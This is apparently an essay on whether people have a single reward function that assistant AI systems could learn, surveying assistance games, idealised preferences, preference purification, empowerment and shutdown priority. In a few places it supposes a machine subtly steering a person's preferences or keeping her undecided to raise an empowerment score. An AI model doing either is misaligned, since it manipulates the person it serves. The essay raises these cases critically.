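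The paper's solution is a robot that expects her to consider how it will interpret her move. Someone who wants the tall shape loses nothing by starting on top, so placing a block at the side can signal the low shape. If the robot treats her as perfectly rational, this signal overcomes any initial doubt. In games where signalling doesn't reduce the reward, the two then do as well as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

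In this example, a roughly rational person can correct a robot that is unsure of the shape, but not one that is confident in the wrong shape. When the robot's initial belief in the low shape is 25 per cent, and it models its own responses as noisy with a β of 1, the paper's formulas imply that her β must be about 1.7 for her signal to change its mind. When its initial belief is 1 per cent, her β must be about 270, because the robot then expects the signal to make so little difference to her that only an almost perfectly rational person would use it consistently.

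The solution can also give worse results with people who aren't trying to signal. A person who wants the tall shape and happens to start at the side would get the low one. If the robot's initial estimate of 25 per cent is accurate, it builds the right shape for people who aren't signalling 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the robot that assumes they act as if alone. The paper defends its robot on the grounds that it responds more to what people do, whether or not its model of them is accurate, and so gives them more control over the result.

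### Where the goals came from

None of these studies could have found that people lack a reward function, because each one either assumed a reward or assigned a goal. Milli and colleagues and Chan and colleagues simulated people with randomly drawn rewards. Malik and colleagues' game defines the person as someone who knows θ, and the block-building paper analyses two preset shapes and reports no human participants. Laidlaw and colleagues did recruit people, but told them which house to build.

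An experimenter could instead let people build whatever they liked. A player without a plan may choose the roof only after seeing the walls, so the assistant's first few walls could influence her choice. The first question influenced the prices people named in the noise experiments in a similar way. The experimenter could give similar players assistants that started differently and compare the finished houses. If the houses differed according to how the assistant started, the players were probably working out what they wanted as they built. If the houses didn't differ in this way, the players may have had something in mind from the start, or they may have ignored the assistant's suggestions.

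## Would an idealised version of the person supply a definite target?

Defenders of assistance games can accept most of the evidence that people's choices are constructed and depend on context. They can reply that θ stands for what a person would want if she corrected her mistakes, learned the relevant facts and thought carefully, rather than for what she actually chooses.

This reply requires dropping the assumption that she observes θ, as Hadfield-Menell conceded on Filan's podcast when discussing a θ that resembles a welfare function. It also works only if correction and reflection would lead her to one answer, or to several similar enough for a machine to aim at.

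### Preferences over whole futures

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the papers on CIRL and the off-switch game, gives the best-known version in *Human Compatible* (2019). He asks the reader to imagine watching two sufficiently detailed films, each showing a life she might go on to lead. She can say which she prefers, or that she is indifferent. Preferences in this sense cover everything she might care about, however far in the future.

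Russell doesn't expect behaviour to reveal these preferences directly. The Go champion Lee Sedol played moves that lost him games against the program AlphaGo, but that doesn't mean he wanted to lose. Russell doesn't expect people to know all their preferences either. He had never tasted durian, a fruit that some people love and others compare to sewage, so he couldn't say whether he would like it. He also grants that some preferences are inconsistent, so no machine could satisfy all of them.

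The reply works well for durian, because one bite would probably settle whether someone likes it. Whole lives are harder to judge, and Russell discusses one reason from Daniel Kahneman's research on memory. In a 1993 experiment, people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same but kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about one degree. When they had to repeat one of the trials, 69 per cent chose the longer one, which contained more pain but left a less unpleasant memory. Someone who knew all this could still reasonably judge a life by how it feels at the time or by how she will look back on it, and watching the two films wouldn't settle which standard she should use.

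### True preferences, advisers and extrapolated wishes

In 1977, the economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which show in her behaviour, from her true preferences. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice.

In 1986, the philosopher Peter Railton refined this idea by asking what a fully informed person would want her actual self to want. What she wants for herself is a poor guide to what her uninformed self needs, because someone who is fully informed has no use for things like a guidebook. Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids.

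Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, suggested in 2004 that a powerful machine should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". For example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so his extrapolated wish is for box B.

Yudkowsky named three of the ways he expected extrapolation to go wrong in harder cases. *Spread* means the extrapolation could end up in many different places, and *muddle* means the result contradicts itself. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. His machine would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, so he didn't assume extrapolation always gives an answer.

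He added that the machine should extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would wish it to. This doesn't settle which procedure to use. A woman's present wishes about how to reflect may be too vague to determine one. Her idealised wishes might be clearer, but the machine needs a procedure to find them. She might also endorse whichever of several procedures she had followed. A year of solitary thought might convince her that people think best alone, while a year of debate might convince her that they think best in company.

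The philosopher David Enoch has asked why anyone who thinks a person's attitudes determine what is good for her should idealise those attitudes at all. We trust a person with good eyesight to tell the time because she is more likely to read the clock correctly. If there is no independent fact about what is good for her that her attitudes could get right, it's unclear what makes one set of conditions better than another. *Against utilitarianism*, a forum post about the philosophical literature on informed desires, leaves open how relevant this objection is to Yudkowsky's proposal. It may matter less there, because a designer can choose a procedure for practical reasons without claiming that it defines what is good, but another designer could then choose a different procedure.

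### Could anyone take in all the information?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable. The idealised person can compare the lives open to her only if she knows what each would be like to live. A description isn't enough, because a description of grief, for example, may not convey it to someone who has never lost anyone.

Suppose she could live each life in turn instead. Earlier lives would affect how she experienced later ones. After a hundred lives, she couldn't fall in love for the first time, or know what it is like to grow up in a closed religious community with no idea of the alternatives. She could avoid this by forgetting each life before she started the next and recovering all the memories at the end. But nobody knows how a person would react to suddenly remembering a hundred lives, or why her reaction should count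 as a sound judgement.

Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's underlying complaint that the limitations removed by idealisation "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". A woman may treasure an evening with her father partly because she doesn't know how many are left. If she knew, she might value it differently, and that change would not obviously correct an error.

Connie Rosati raises a related problem in *Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). How a fact strikes someone depends on her temperament and what she already cares about. Appreciating a monk's life from the inside takes different traits from appreciating a boxer's, so there may be no single point of view from which she could appreciate both. If we change her traits until she can, her verdict will depend on the changes we made. Rosati also cites Allan Gibbard's view that comparing how good two lives would be for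 one person raises the same problem as comparing the welfare of two people.

Some choices change the preferences by which a person will later judge them. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines someone who will wish she were single if she marries, and wish she were married if she stays single. Even an adviser who knew all her preferences couldn't use them to find the better option, because she would prefer whichever one she didn't choose. The woman who might emigrate could have the opposite problem if she would come to prefer whichever country she lived in, since either decision would then seem right to her.

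These objections are strongest against comparisons of entire lives. Lonnie's adviser needs to know about dehydration and milk, and more experience of other lives is unlikely to change the advice. A machine that books a cottage or reorganises files would mostly face questions like Lonnie's. The objections matter more for a machine with broad influence over a person's career, friendships and home, where the person's choices are also least informative.

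### The order of arguments

Even if a person could take in all the relevant facts, the desires she ended up with might depend on how the facts were presented. Loeb (1995) raises this objection to the philosopher Richard Brandt's view that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. He attributes the problem to the causal form of such theories, which appeal to what the information would cause her to want.

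Suppose a woman gives 10 per cent of her income to charity. One argument would persuade her to give five percentage points more, and another would persuade her to double what she gives. Even if she makes no mistake in arithmetic, the amount she ends up giving depends on which argument she hears first. If she hears them in that order, she goes from 10 per cent to 15 and then to 30. In the reverse order, she goes from 10 to 20 and then to 25.

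The order in which someone receives ordinary evidence doesn't change the conclusion it supports. If one fact triples the odds that a charity is effective and another halves them, the odds end up one and a half times as high whichever comes first. The order of the arguments matters in her case because the effect of each one depends on the position she has already reached.

The end points can also be much farther apart. Suppose her father needs care, and she once promised that he would never go into a home. One argument is that a promise binds even when it becomes hard to keep. Another is that what matters is the quality of his care, which would be better in a nearby home than with her. Accepting the first may give her a reason to reject the second as an excuse, while accepting the second may lead her to see the promise as a well-meant mistake. Each position is coherent, and she would endorse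 whichever she reached.

She could try to remove the effect of order by hearing everything before accepting anything. That would help if she already had a settled way to weigh promises against care. If she didn't, she would have to settle on one, and her choice might depend on which case she considered first.

A better reply is that a machine may not need a unique end point. In the charity example, both end points imply that 10 per cent is too little and 40 too much, and they differ only over amounts between 25 and 30. Likewise, no plausible course of reflection would lead the woman with the disabled father to want a holiday cottage that he can't enter. If reflection usually led to similar views, the target would be imprecise but still definite enough for most decisions.

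Nobody can run the full procedure on a real person, so we don't know how similar the end points would be. Agreement seems likely about disasters and ordinary comforts, but less likely about religion, family duties, or which new kinds of life are worth having. On those questions, small differences between starting points may grow as reflection continues.

### Preference purification

Economists face a practical version of the same problem when they want to judge policies by people's preferences but those preferences shift with the wording of a question. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, describe a common solution, which is to treat the inconsistent choices as mistakes and work out what the person would have chosen without them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the "nudge", define mistakes as choices the person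 would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

An experiment by Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler shows why this is difficult. They asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug and asked whether they would sell it for the same sums. Everyone would leave with either a mug or money, but the median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. The gap looks irrational, but we can't tell from it whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

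The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to avoid guessing what an idealised version of a person would choose. They separate the options she can choose from the "ancillary conditions", such as wording, that a planner regards as irrelevant to her welfare. One option counts as better than another only if she never chooses the second when both are available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

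| Money on offer | When choosing | When selling | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | Takes the mug | Keeps the mug | Mug is better |
| $5 | Takes the money | Keeps the mug | No ranking |
| $9 | Takes the money | Sells the mug | Money is better |

The rule can't rank options in a circle. If A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, she could never choose any of the three from a menu that contained them all. But the rule can leave many options unranked, and Bernheim and Rangel accept that this leaves the planner with some ambiguity. It ranks none of the options for the person in the colloquium example, who picks A over B, B over C and C over A, and sometimes picks each from a menu of all three.

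Bernheim and Rangel suggest narrowing the gaps by discarding choices made when something impaired the person's attention, information processing or ability to carry out her plans. This works well for someone who misreads a complicated electricity tariff. As Infante and colleagues note, the tariffs can be ranked objectively, because the same electricity is better at a lower price. Discarding choices doesn't help with the mug, since neither question seems to impair anyone's thinking.

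Other economists model the bias and then remove its effect. Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker considered a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. They would fit a model that includes distorted probabilities and extra sensitivity to losses, then reset both to the values that expected utility theory requires. If we treated the whole gap in the mug experiment as a bias towards avoiding losses, we would divide the selling price by about 2.3 and conclude that the mug is worth $3.12. That answer is definite, but it depends on treating sensitivity to losses as an error, which is the kind of normative assumption that inferring rewards from behaviour also requires.

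Infante and colleagues argue that these methods treat a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. On this view, removing the shell's errors would reveal the inner agent's consistent preferences. They see no evidence for such an agent. Psychologists have to explain consistent choices as much as inconsistent ones, and the theory of fast and slow thinking doesn't imply that the slow system could produce a complete set of preferences by itself.

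They test the picture with a thought experiment about a cafeteria, where an ordinary man called Joe picks cream cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe except that he has perfect information, memory, intelligence and self-control. He knows how much the cake would please him and how much the fruit would benefit his health. If these facts and his other judgements don't determine which is worth more, he has no reason to prefer either. He still feels Joe's inclination towards the one at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by following it, so his choice can depend on the display even though he makes no errors.

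If a rational person must always have a preference, SuperReasoner would have to make one up. But an arbitrary preference invented by an imaginary person was hardly in Joe already, and a machine would have no way to discover it.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whom Infante and colleagues also criticise, describes a preference as a person's overall judgement of which option is better, given everything they think is relevant. On this view, sound reasoning rules out circular preferences and irrelevant influences, but Hausman doesn't claim that it always produces a ranking. In their reply to him, *On the Econ within* (2016), Infante and colleagues acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack.

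*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. An economist can ask which preferences would fit together without supposing that a perfect reasoner exists inside the person. This seems to answer the psychological objection, but it doesn't guarantee a unique result, because there is usually more than one way to make conflicting attitudes fit together.

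### Armstrong's synthesis

Stuart Armstrong accepts that the target has to be built. In 2019 he set out a research programme for combining a person's contradictory preferences at a given time into one utility function. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the programme as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning. The machine does most of the inference, while people supply the assumptions and the method for combining the preferences.

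Armstrong starts from what he calls partial preferences. These are comparisons in a person's mental models between situations that differ in one respect, as when she wishes she were rich rather than poor, or avoids an alley because she imagines a mugging. Identifying them requires evidence about how she thinks as well as how she behaves, and Armstrong hopes to use this added evidence to get round his own theorem about planners and rewards. He recognises that treating these mental comparisons as her preferences is a normative assumption.

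She has only a few such comparisons in mind at any moment, so the machine also considers how she would answer short hypothetical questions. Armstrong excludes long chains of questions, because they could create the preferences they were meant to reveal. The machine then groups similar partial preferences, extends each group to situations she hasn't considered, puts the results on a common scale and adds them up:

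U(x) = w₁ · u₁(x) + w₂ · u₂(x) + …

Here each u scores a situation x in one respect, and each w is the weight given to that respect. Her meta-preferences, which are preferences about what to prefer, adjust the weights. If she is afraid of flying and wishes she weren't, that wish lowers the weight of the fear. If she wants to be more generous, her generous preferences gain weight.

*Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a simple agent with contradictory and incomplete preferences, to try to capture them all in one function. Working through the example also suggested that there might be a cleaner way to combine the partial preferences.

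The choice of method can change the answer. Suppose a job in Leeds pays £10,000 more than one in Lisbon, but the Lisbon job would leave her two more evenings a week for friends. Pay and evenings have equal weight, and the machine scores each from 0 to 1 across some range of jobs. In her own field, pay varies by £20,000 and free evenings by five a week, so Leeds is ahead by 0.5 on pay, Lisbon is ahead by 0.4 on evenings, and she should take Leeds. Across all the jobs she can imagine, pay varies by £100,000 and free evenings by seven a week, so Leeds is ahead by only 0.1 on pay, Lisbon is ahead by about 0.29 on evenings, and she should take Lisbon.

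Her own judgements about how many evenings are worth £10,000 could fix the scale, and Armstrong would use them where they exist. But such exchange rates seem to shift most with anchors and context. If she has no settled rate, the method has to supply one.

Armstrong acknowledges that the procedure constructs a utility function rather than discovering one, and he aims for an adequate result, not an ideal one. He wants a utility function because he expects less orderly preferences to keep changing until they become stable, and he would rather choose a good stable result than accept whatever they drift into. He hopes the arbitrary steps won't matter much, because nearly everyone has strong, general preferences against being killed or left completely alone, and any reasonable way of adding up preferences should rule out such outcomes.

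This hope is plausible for disasters that people already recognise, but less so for situations far outside anyone's experience. For example, a woman may care about conscious creatures, but extending that preference to every possible machine requires a view about which machines are conscious, and her past judgements may not provide one.

She may also reject the result. Armstrong expects that if a machine told someone what she really preferred, she would almost certainly disagree. He considers involving her in constructing the function, and even letting the machine subtly steer her towards one that seemed safe. If the machine steered her, her eventual agreement would be poor evidence that the function captured what she wanted.

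### Must reflection end in coherence?

Many people who expect a single idealised answer assume that inconsistent preferences leave a person worse off, so a thoughtful person would eliminate them. The main argument for this is the money pump, a series of trades like the one that cost the man with the apple threepence.

The argument for completeness is that incomplete preferences can lead a person to lose money. The woman who can't rank Leeds against Lisbon could swap Leeds with the £500 bonus for Lisbon, and then swap Lisbon for Leeds without the bonus. A person with complete preferences would never lose £500 this way, so rationality seems to require the woman to rank the two.

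Elliott Thornley's rule is never to accept an offer worse than one already turned down. It blocks the second swap without filling the gap. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who defends money-pump arguments in a 2022 book, would object to letting past offers affect the choice. When she decides about the second swap, her options are Lisbon and Leeds without the bonus, as they would be if nobody had ever offered her a bonus. If a rational choice depends only on what is still possible, she should be free to accept the swap in both cases.

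But it's hard to see why she must ignore the past. She remembers the bonus and can see that the swap would complete a bad series of trades. Refusing it leaves her no worse off by her own ranking. People also let the past affect their choices in other ways that seem reasonable. For example, a promise made on Friday can change what someone prefers to do on Saturday.

Another worry is that the rule would gradually make her behave as if her preferences were complete, since each offer she turns down restricts what she can accept later. Sami Petersen argued in 2023 that this effect is limited, and that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid exploitation without coming to act as if their preferences were complete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite his work. If they and Petersen are right, a person could reflect perfectly and still have incomplete preferences, leaving θ partly undefined.

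Money pumps give people a good reason to avoid circular preferences, but they don't determine which preference to change. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A can remove the circle by reversing any one of these preferences. Depending on which one she reverses, she will rank A, B or C first, and all three rankings are equally safe from exploitation.

The statistician Leonard Savage faced a choice like this when he first saw a version of Allais's questions. He preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, which broke the axioms of his own theory. He rewrote the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets.

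| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 2 to 11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
| 12 to 100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |

Savage decided to ignore tickets 12 to 100 because both gambles in each pair pay the same on them. On the remaining tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 is identical to Gamble 4. He kept his preference for Gamble 1, switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, and believed he had corrected an error. He could have satisfied the axioms just as well by keeping Gamble 4 and switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. Savage wrote that deduction is typically little help in such cases and that a person must decide by reflection. He admitted that he still felt drawn to his original answers.

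## Can a machine help without assuming a single reward function?

A person may still have more than one defensible answer after careful reflection, so some researchers have looked for ways to help her without first settling on one θ.

Suppose a woman has £400 left each month after paying her bills. On payday she tells an assistant program to put all of it into a savings account that charges £15 for early withdrawals. Three weeks later her friends plan a weekend away, and she tells the program to take £300 out again. This happens every month for six months. A machine that tried to infer a single reward function could treat either instruction as a mistake, or combine them and infer that she hardly cares whether she saves or spends, but neither inference would help it much in the seventh month.

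### Rewards for one task at a time

The smallest change is to keep reward functions but limit each one to a narrow task. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people are usually willing to trade off their values when they buy groceries or plan a trip, because they know roughly how much quality matters relative to cost, or time relative to comfort. A program for such a task takes a request, does a limited amount of computing and stops. It doesn't model the rest of the person's life, so it has no incentive to interfere there.

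The woman could use one program to pick a savings account, weighing interest against ease of access, and another to book a hotel for the weekend, weighing price against distance from the station. If she will walk ten more minutes to save £5, the booking program can learn this from a few of her choices and use it to compare hotels. Neither program decides whether she should put the money into savings or spend it on a weekend away.

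The experiments on budget choices support this design, because a simple function often came close to fitting what people did within one task. If the program learned her reward function badly, it might still book her a miserable hotel, but the error wouldn't give it a reason to rearrange her finances.

The difficulty is deciding where one task ends and another begins. The money she saves is the same money she spends, so two programs can undo each other's work even if each does its own task perfectly. Every month, one locks up £400 and the other pays £15 to release £300, which costs her £180 a year. This is a money pump in which both trades follow from her own instructions, and neither program is designed to detect it. Merging them into one program with a reward for each context would again give the program an incentive to steer her between contexts.

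### Several utilities at once

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* keeps the assistance game but allows the person to have several utility functions. The woman might have one for security and another for friendship.

| Option | Security | Friendship |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the £400 in savings | 4 | 1 |
| Take out £300 for the weekend | 1 | 4 |

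The machine ranks one option above another only if the first is better on one criterion and no worse on the other, so it can't rank these two options.

In the game, the person first tells the machine about some of her choices, and she can say that she is unable to choose. The machine estimates her utilities from these answers and tracks its uncertainty. It then considers a change to the status quo, and can make the change, do nothing or let her decide. In one illustration, a machine recovered the shape of two hidden utilities from 100 simulated choices of this kind.

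Letting her leave options unranked matters because forced choices can make a rational person look careless. Suppose the weight she gives security when she has to choose varies from day to day, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. She takes the money out whenever the weight falls below 0.5, about 16 per cent of the time. A machine that assumes she has one utility function will treat those withdrawals as errors, which give it less reason to defer to her. But her choices vary only when her values conflict. If two accounts differed only in the interest they paid, she would pick the better one every time.

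The paper proves that once the machine allows for unranked options, deferring to a rational person is never dominated, meaning no other action is better on one utility without being worse on another. This recovers only part of the original off-switch result, because acting without asking may not be dominated either. Taking out the £300 scores 1 and 4 on the two utilities, and leaving it scores 4 and 1, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer either. In such cases the paper's machine takes no action. If the person makes mistakes, whether the machine should defer depends on the details, as it did with one utility.

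This model fits the evidence that people's concerns are steadier than the rates at which they trade them off. But it assumes that a person given the choice will keep the status quo unless a change is better in every respect. The woman violates this assumption by giving up friendship for security on payday and reversing the trade three weeks later.

The machine also needs a complete list of her utilities. It might calculate that if she is going to withdraw £300 anyway, she would be £15 better off keeping that money in an account with no charges. This is a clear improvement on the two utilities in the table. But if she chose the account because the charge makes it harder to give in, the change is worse on a third utility that the machine has left out.

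The "non-Archimedean" part of the title concerns shutdown. Suppose the designers give the machine a bonus for obeying an order to stop. If the machine has 12 transfers left, each worth up to 10 points, the bonus must be more than 120. With 100 left it must be more than 1,000, so no finite bonus is always large enough. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because infinity plus 5 equals infinity plus 9, so good and bad transfers would get the same score. The paper proposes comparing options first by whether they obey the order, and by their transfers only when there is a tie. This drops the continuity axiom, since no amount of success at the task can make up for disobedience.

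Designers would build this priority in, because a machine may fail to learn it from examples. The priority must also depend on what the person has ordered, since a machine that always valued being off would try to get itself switched off. The same approach works less well for rules that are much vaguer than an order to stop. A rule against ever risking debt, placed above everything else, would forbid almost all of the woman's spending, because nearly every purchase carries some tiny risk.

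### A new θ in every round

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let the person's θ differ between rounds, so the woman can be a saver on payday and a spender three weeks later. As in the original game, only she sees θ. In each round she acts, the machine responds, and both receive a score between 0 and 1.

The standard of success compares their total score with what they could have earned:

assistance regret = α · (best total) − (actual total)

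The best total is what the best fixed pair of rules, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. One rule gives the woman's action for each θ, and the other gives the machine's response to each action. In her case, the best rules are that she asks for what she wants at the time and the machine does it. The multiplier α is 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. No fast algorithm can guarantee a higher share of the best total in every game unless a widely held conjecture about the difficulty of computing is false.

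With the paper's algorithms, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. In the basic version, regret grows roughly as T^(3/4), so halving the average takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the person and the machine agree at the start on a code that links sequences of her actions to ways of responding, regret grows roughly as the square root of T, and halving the average takes about four times as many rounds.

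A machine can meet this standard and still help badly. Suppose 70 per cent of the woman's instructions are to save, and each round scores 1 if the machine does what she wants and 0 if it doesn't. A machine that always saved would earn 70 per cent of the best possible total. It would comfortably meet the standard, even though it refused every weekend away she asked for. The algorithms may do much better in practice, since the guarantee covers the worst case.

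The design also makes some strong assumptions to let θ change. The machine sees the score after every round, so something has to measure how well its response suited her. She has to follow a particular learning algorithm, which works out a joint plan for both players and changes it only rarely. Adding up the scores treats the saver's and the spender's scores as comparable. Because each score depends only on the current round, the model can't represent how money she spends in the third week reduces her savings on the next payday.

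The guarantee also holds only if the sequence of θs is fixed in advance, and the woman's may not be. She may ask for £300 back because the machine left her with nothing to spend on payday.

### Keeping her options open

A machine might also help someone by increasing her control over what happens, without asking what she wants to do with it. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, train machines to do this. Their measure of control, called effective empowerment, starts from the average value of

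log [ P(future | present, her action) / P(future | present) ]

which is how much her action reveals about what will happen. The machine tries to keep this high over time.

Suppose the woman asks for her money in half of all months. If the machine always does as she asks, her request determines whether she spends the money, so it gives one bit of information about the outcome. This falls to 0.53 bits if the machine does the opposite 10 per cent of the time, and to zero if it ignores her. The machine can estimate this amount of information by observing what follows her actions, so it never has to infer a reward.

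Myers and colleagues tested the method with simulated people. In one task, the machine moved obstacles on a grid while a simulated person tried to reach a goal. With many obstacles, the method did far better than an earlier one based on empowerment. They also tested it in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen, with a simulated partner that had learned by imitation. The table shows the average score in three kitchens.

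| Kitchen | Empowerment | Inferred reward | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

These results are promising for empowerment, but they are weaker evidence about reward inference in general. In the first kitchen, the helper that inferred a reward did slightly better than one that moved at random, but it did about the same in the second and much worse in the third, so it wasn't a strong competitor.

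A machine can empower a person without assuming a reward function, but the argument that this is good for her still relies on rewards. Myers and colleagues prove that, when the machine looks far enough ahead, higher empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for the person's average reward. The proof assumes that she is Boltzmann-rational, and it averages over possible reward functions, with every state of the world equally likely to be valuable. For the woman, this means assuming that being overdrawn is as likely to be her goal as being on holiday with her friends.

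Empowerment also fits her payday instruction badly. She asked the program to make the money harder to reach, but a machine designed to preserve her options would leave it where she could spend it. Myers and colleagues recognise this problem. Their example is that having a child leaves a family with fewer choices of holiday, and they don't want machines to discourage people from having children.

Another problem is that the measure depends on how she actually behaves. If she asked for her money in only one month out of 20, and the machine always complied, her request would be worth just 0.29 bits. She would have as much control as before, but the machine would get a lower score because she was more settled. A machine trained on this measure could therefore score higher by keeping her undecided.

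*The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) cites a successor by Ellis, Myers and colleagues, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2026), which extends the idea to agents built on language models.

### The standards of a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an assistant that works across a person's whole life should instead aim to meet the standards of its role. They suggest that a good assistant admits it is unsure what she wants and doesn't assume that her preferences in one setting apply in another. When a choice is hard, it helps her understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It respects the values behind her requests and lets them change without manipulating her. It also considers other people's interests.

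In the seventh month, such an assistant might show the woman what she did in the previous six, point out that she has paid £90 in charges, and ask whether she wants to set some money aside for weekends. It would still learn what she likes, such as which friends she travels with, and use this to help her, but it would not define good help as satisfying those preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already train chatbots in roughly this way. The people who compare a chatbot's answers usually judge which is more helpful or less harmful, rather than which they personally want. This suggests that machines can learn standards from examples, but it is weaker evidence that they can apply those standards when someone's instructions conflict.

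The standards can also conflict. Respect for the woman's choice seems to require the assistant to release her £300, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say that a person's values can take priority over her immediate requests. Here, the assistant has to judge whether saving expresses her values and the weekend is an impulse, or whether she values friendship and saves out of anxiety. This is the old problem of separating a person's wishes from her mistakes, which her behaviour alone can't solve. The assistant's role makes the problem less urgent, because it can ask her, and can follow an agreed default if she doesn't know.

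Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want everyone with a stake in the standards to negotiate and agree on them. There may be little existing work to build on. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in. They gathered these papers through citations of four influential ones, all closely tied to training on human feedback, so their sample may exaggerate the field's reliance on preferences.

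### Limits on changing what people want

An assistant that talks to the woman every month will probably affect what she wants. If it congratulates her whenever she saves, she may come to care more about saving. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that designers should plan for this influence, since they can't eliminate it.

In their model, the person's preferences and beliefs are part of a state that changes as she interacts with the machine. Her preferences have four layers: momentary wants, practical goals, longer commitments tied to her identity, and general values. The machine tries to improve her well-being over the whole course of events, subject to five limits:

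- it must not create too much conflict between the layers;
- she must be able to endorse the course of events when she looks back on it;
- it must not move her preferences too far from where they would otherwise have gone;
- it must not make her factual beliefs less accurate;
- when it is unsure what she wants, it must favour keeping her options open.

The third limit needs a baseline. Suppose the weight the woman gives to saving would stay at 0.5 without the congratulations but rises by 0.02 a month with them. After a year the gap is 0.24, and the 12 monthly gaps add up to 1.56. Kanwal and Tran would cap both the gap at each moment and the total. They intend the first cap to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits only the size of the gap, so it would allow a sudden jump to just below the cap.

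The second limit also has a weakness, because it uses the preferences the woman has at the end, which the machine helped to form. If the messages turn her into a contented saver, she will approve of them afterwards. The cap on influence therefore has to provide most of the protection, and what it allows depends on the baseline. The messages may look like heavy interference compared with silence, but not compared with a human adviser who nags.

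Kanwal and Tran offer a framework without experiments and don't specify how large the limits should be. They also acknowledge that once preferences can change, the aim isn't fully defined until someone decides which changes are improvements. Micah Carroll and colleagues had earlier proposed a way to reduce the need for such judgements, in which the machine picks only policies that are at least as good as doing nothing under every reward function being considered. Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always passes this test, so the machine would often do nothing. It would then leave the woman's £400 in her current account, whatever she had asked for.

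### Has the target come back?

A defender of assistance games could say that these designs only hide the reward function, because each still gives the machine some standard of success to pursue.

This is largely true of the design with a new θ in every round, which needs a number for how well each round went. It is also true of Kanwal and Tran's proposal, whose machine estimates the person's "true experienced well-being". Both drop the assumption that her preferences are stable, but they still assume there is a fact about how well things are going for her, which someone can measure or estimate.

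Empowerment depends on a judgement about what matters, which is made in choosing how to describe the world. Suppose the machine's records distinguish 50 kinds of coffee, and the woman is equally likely to order any of them. Her order then carries 5.6 bits of information, while a choice between saving and spending carries one bit if both are equally likely. A machine that used these records would work harder to protect her choice of coffee than her control over her savings. To prevent this, the designers would have to decide which differences between futures are important, and a reward function would have supplied much of that information.

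This objection is less damaging to role standards. θ is supposed to be a fact about the woman, and there may be no such fact. A rule that an assistant must mention charges before it moves money makes no claim about her. It may be a bad rule, but people can write it down, argue about it and check whether the assistant followed it, whether or not she has a θ. The same is true of the rule that an order to stop takes priority over every task.

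But such rules also settle fewer questions. For example, a duty to mention the £15 charge doesn't determine whether she should go away for the weekend. If she has no settled view about how much a weekend with friends is worth, the assistant is right not to supply one. But she may have one, perhaps because she is saving for a house deposit and has turned down every trip over £100. An assistant that refuses to infer her view will then keep asking her questions she has already answered.

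Designers don't have to use the same approach for every decision. A machine could look for a single θ that fits the woman's instructions so far, then test it on her instructions in the seventh and eighth months. It would act on θ only for the kinds of decision where θ predicted her instructions well, and ask her about the rest.
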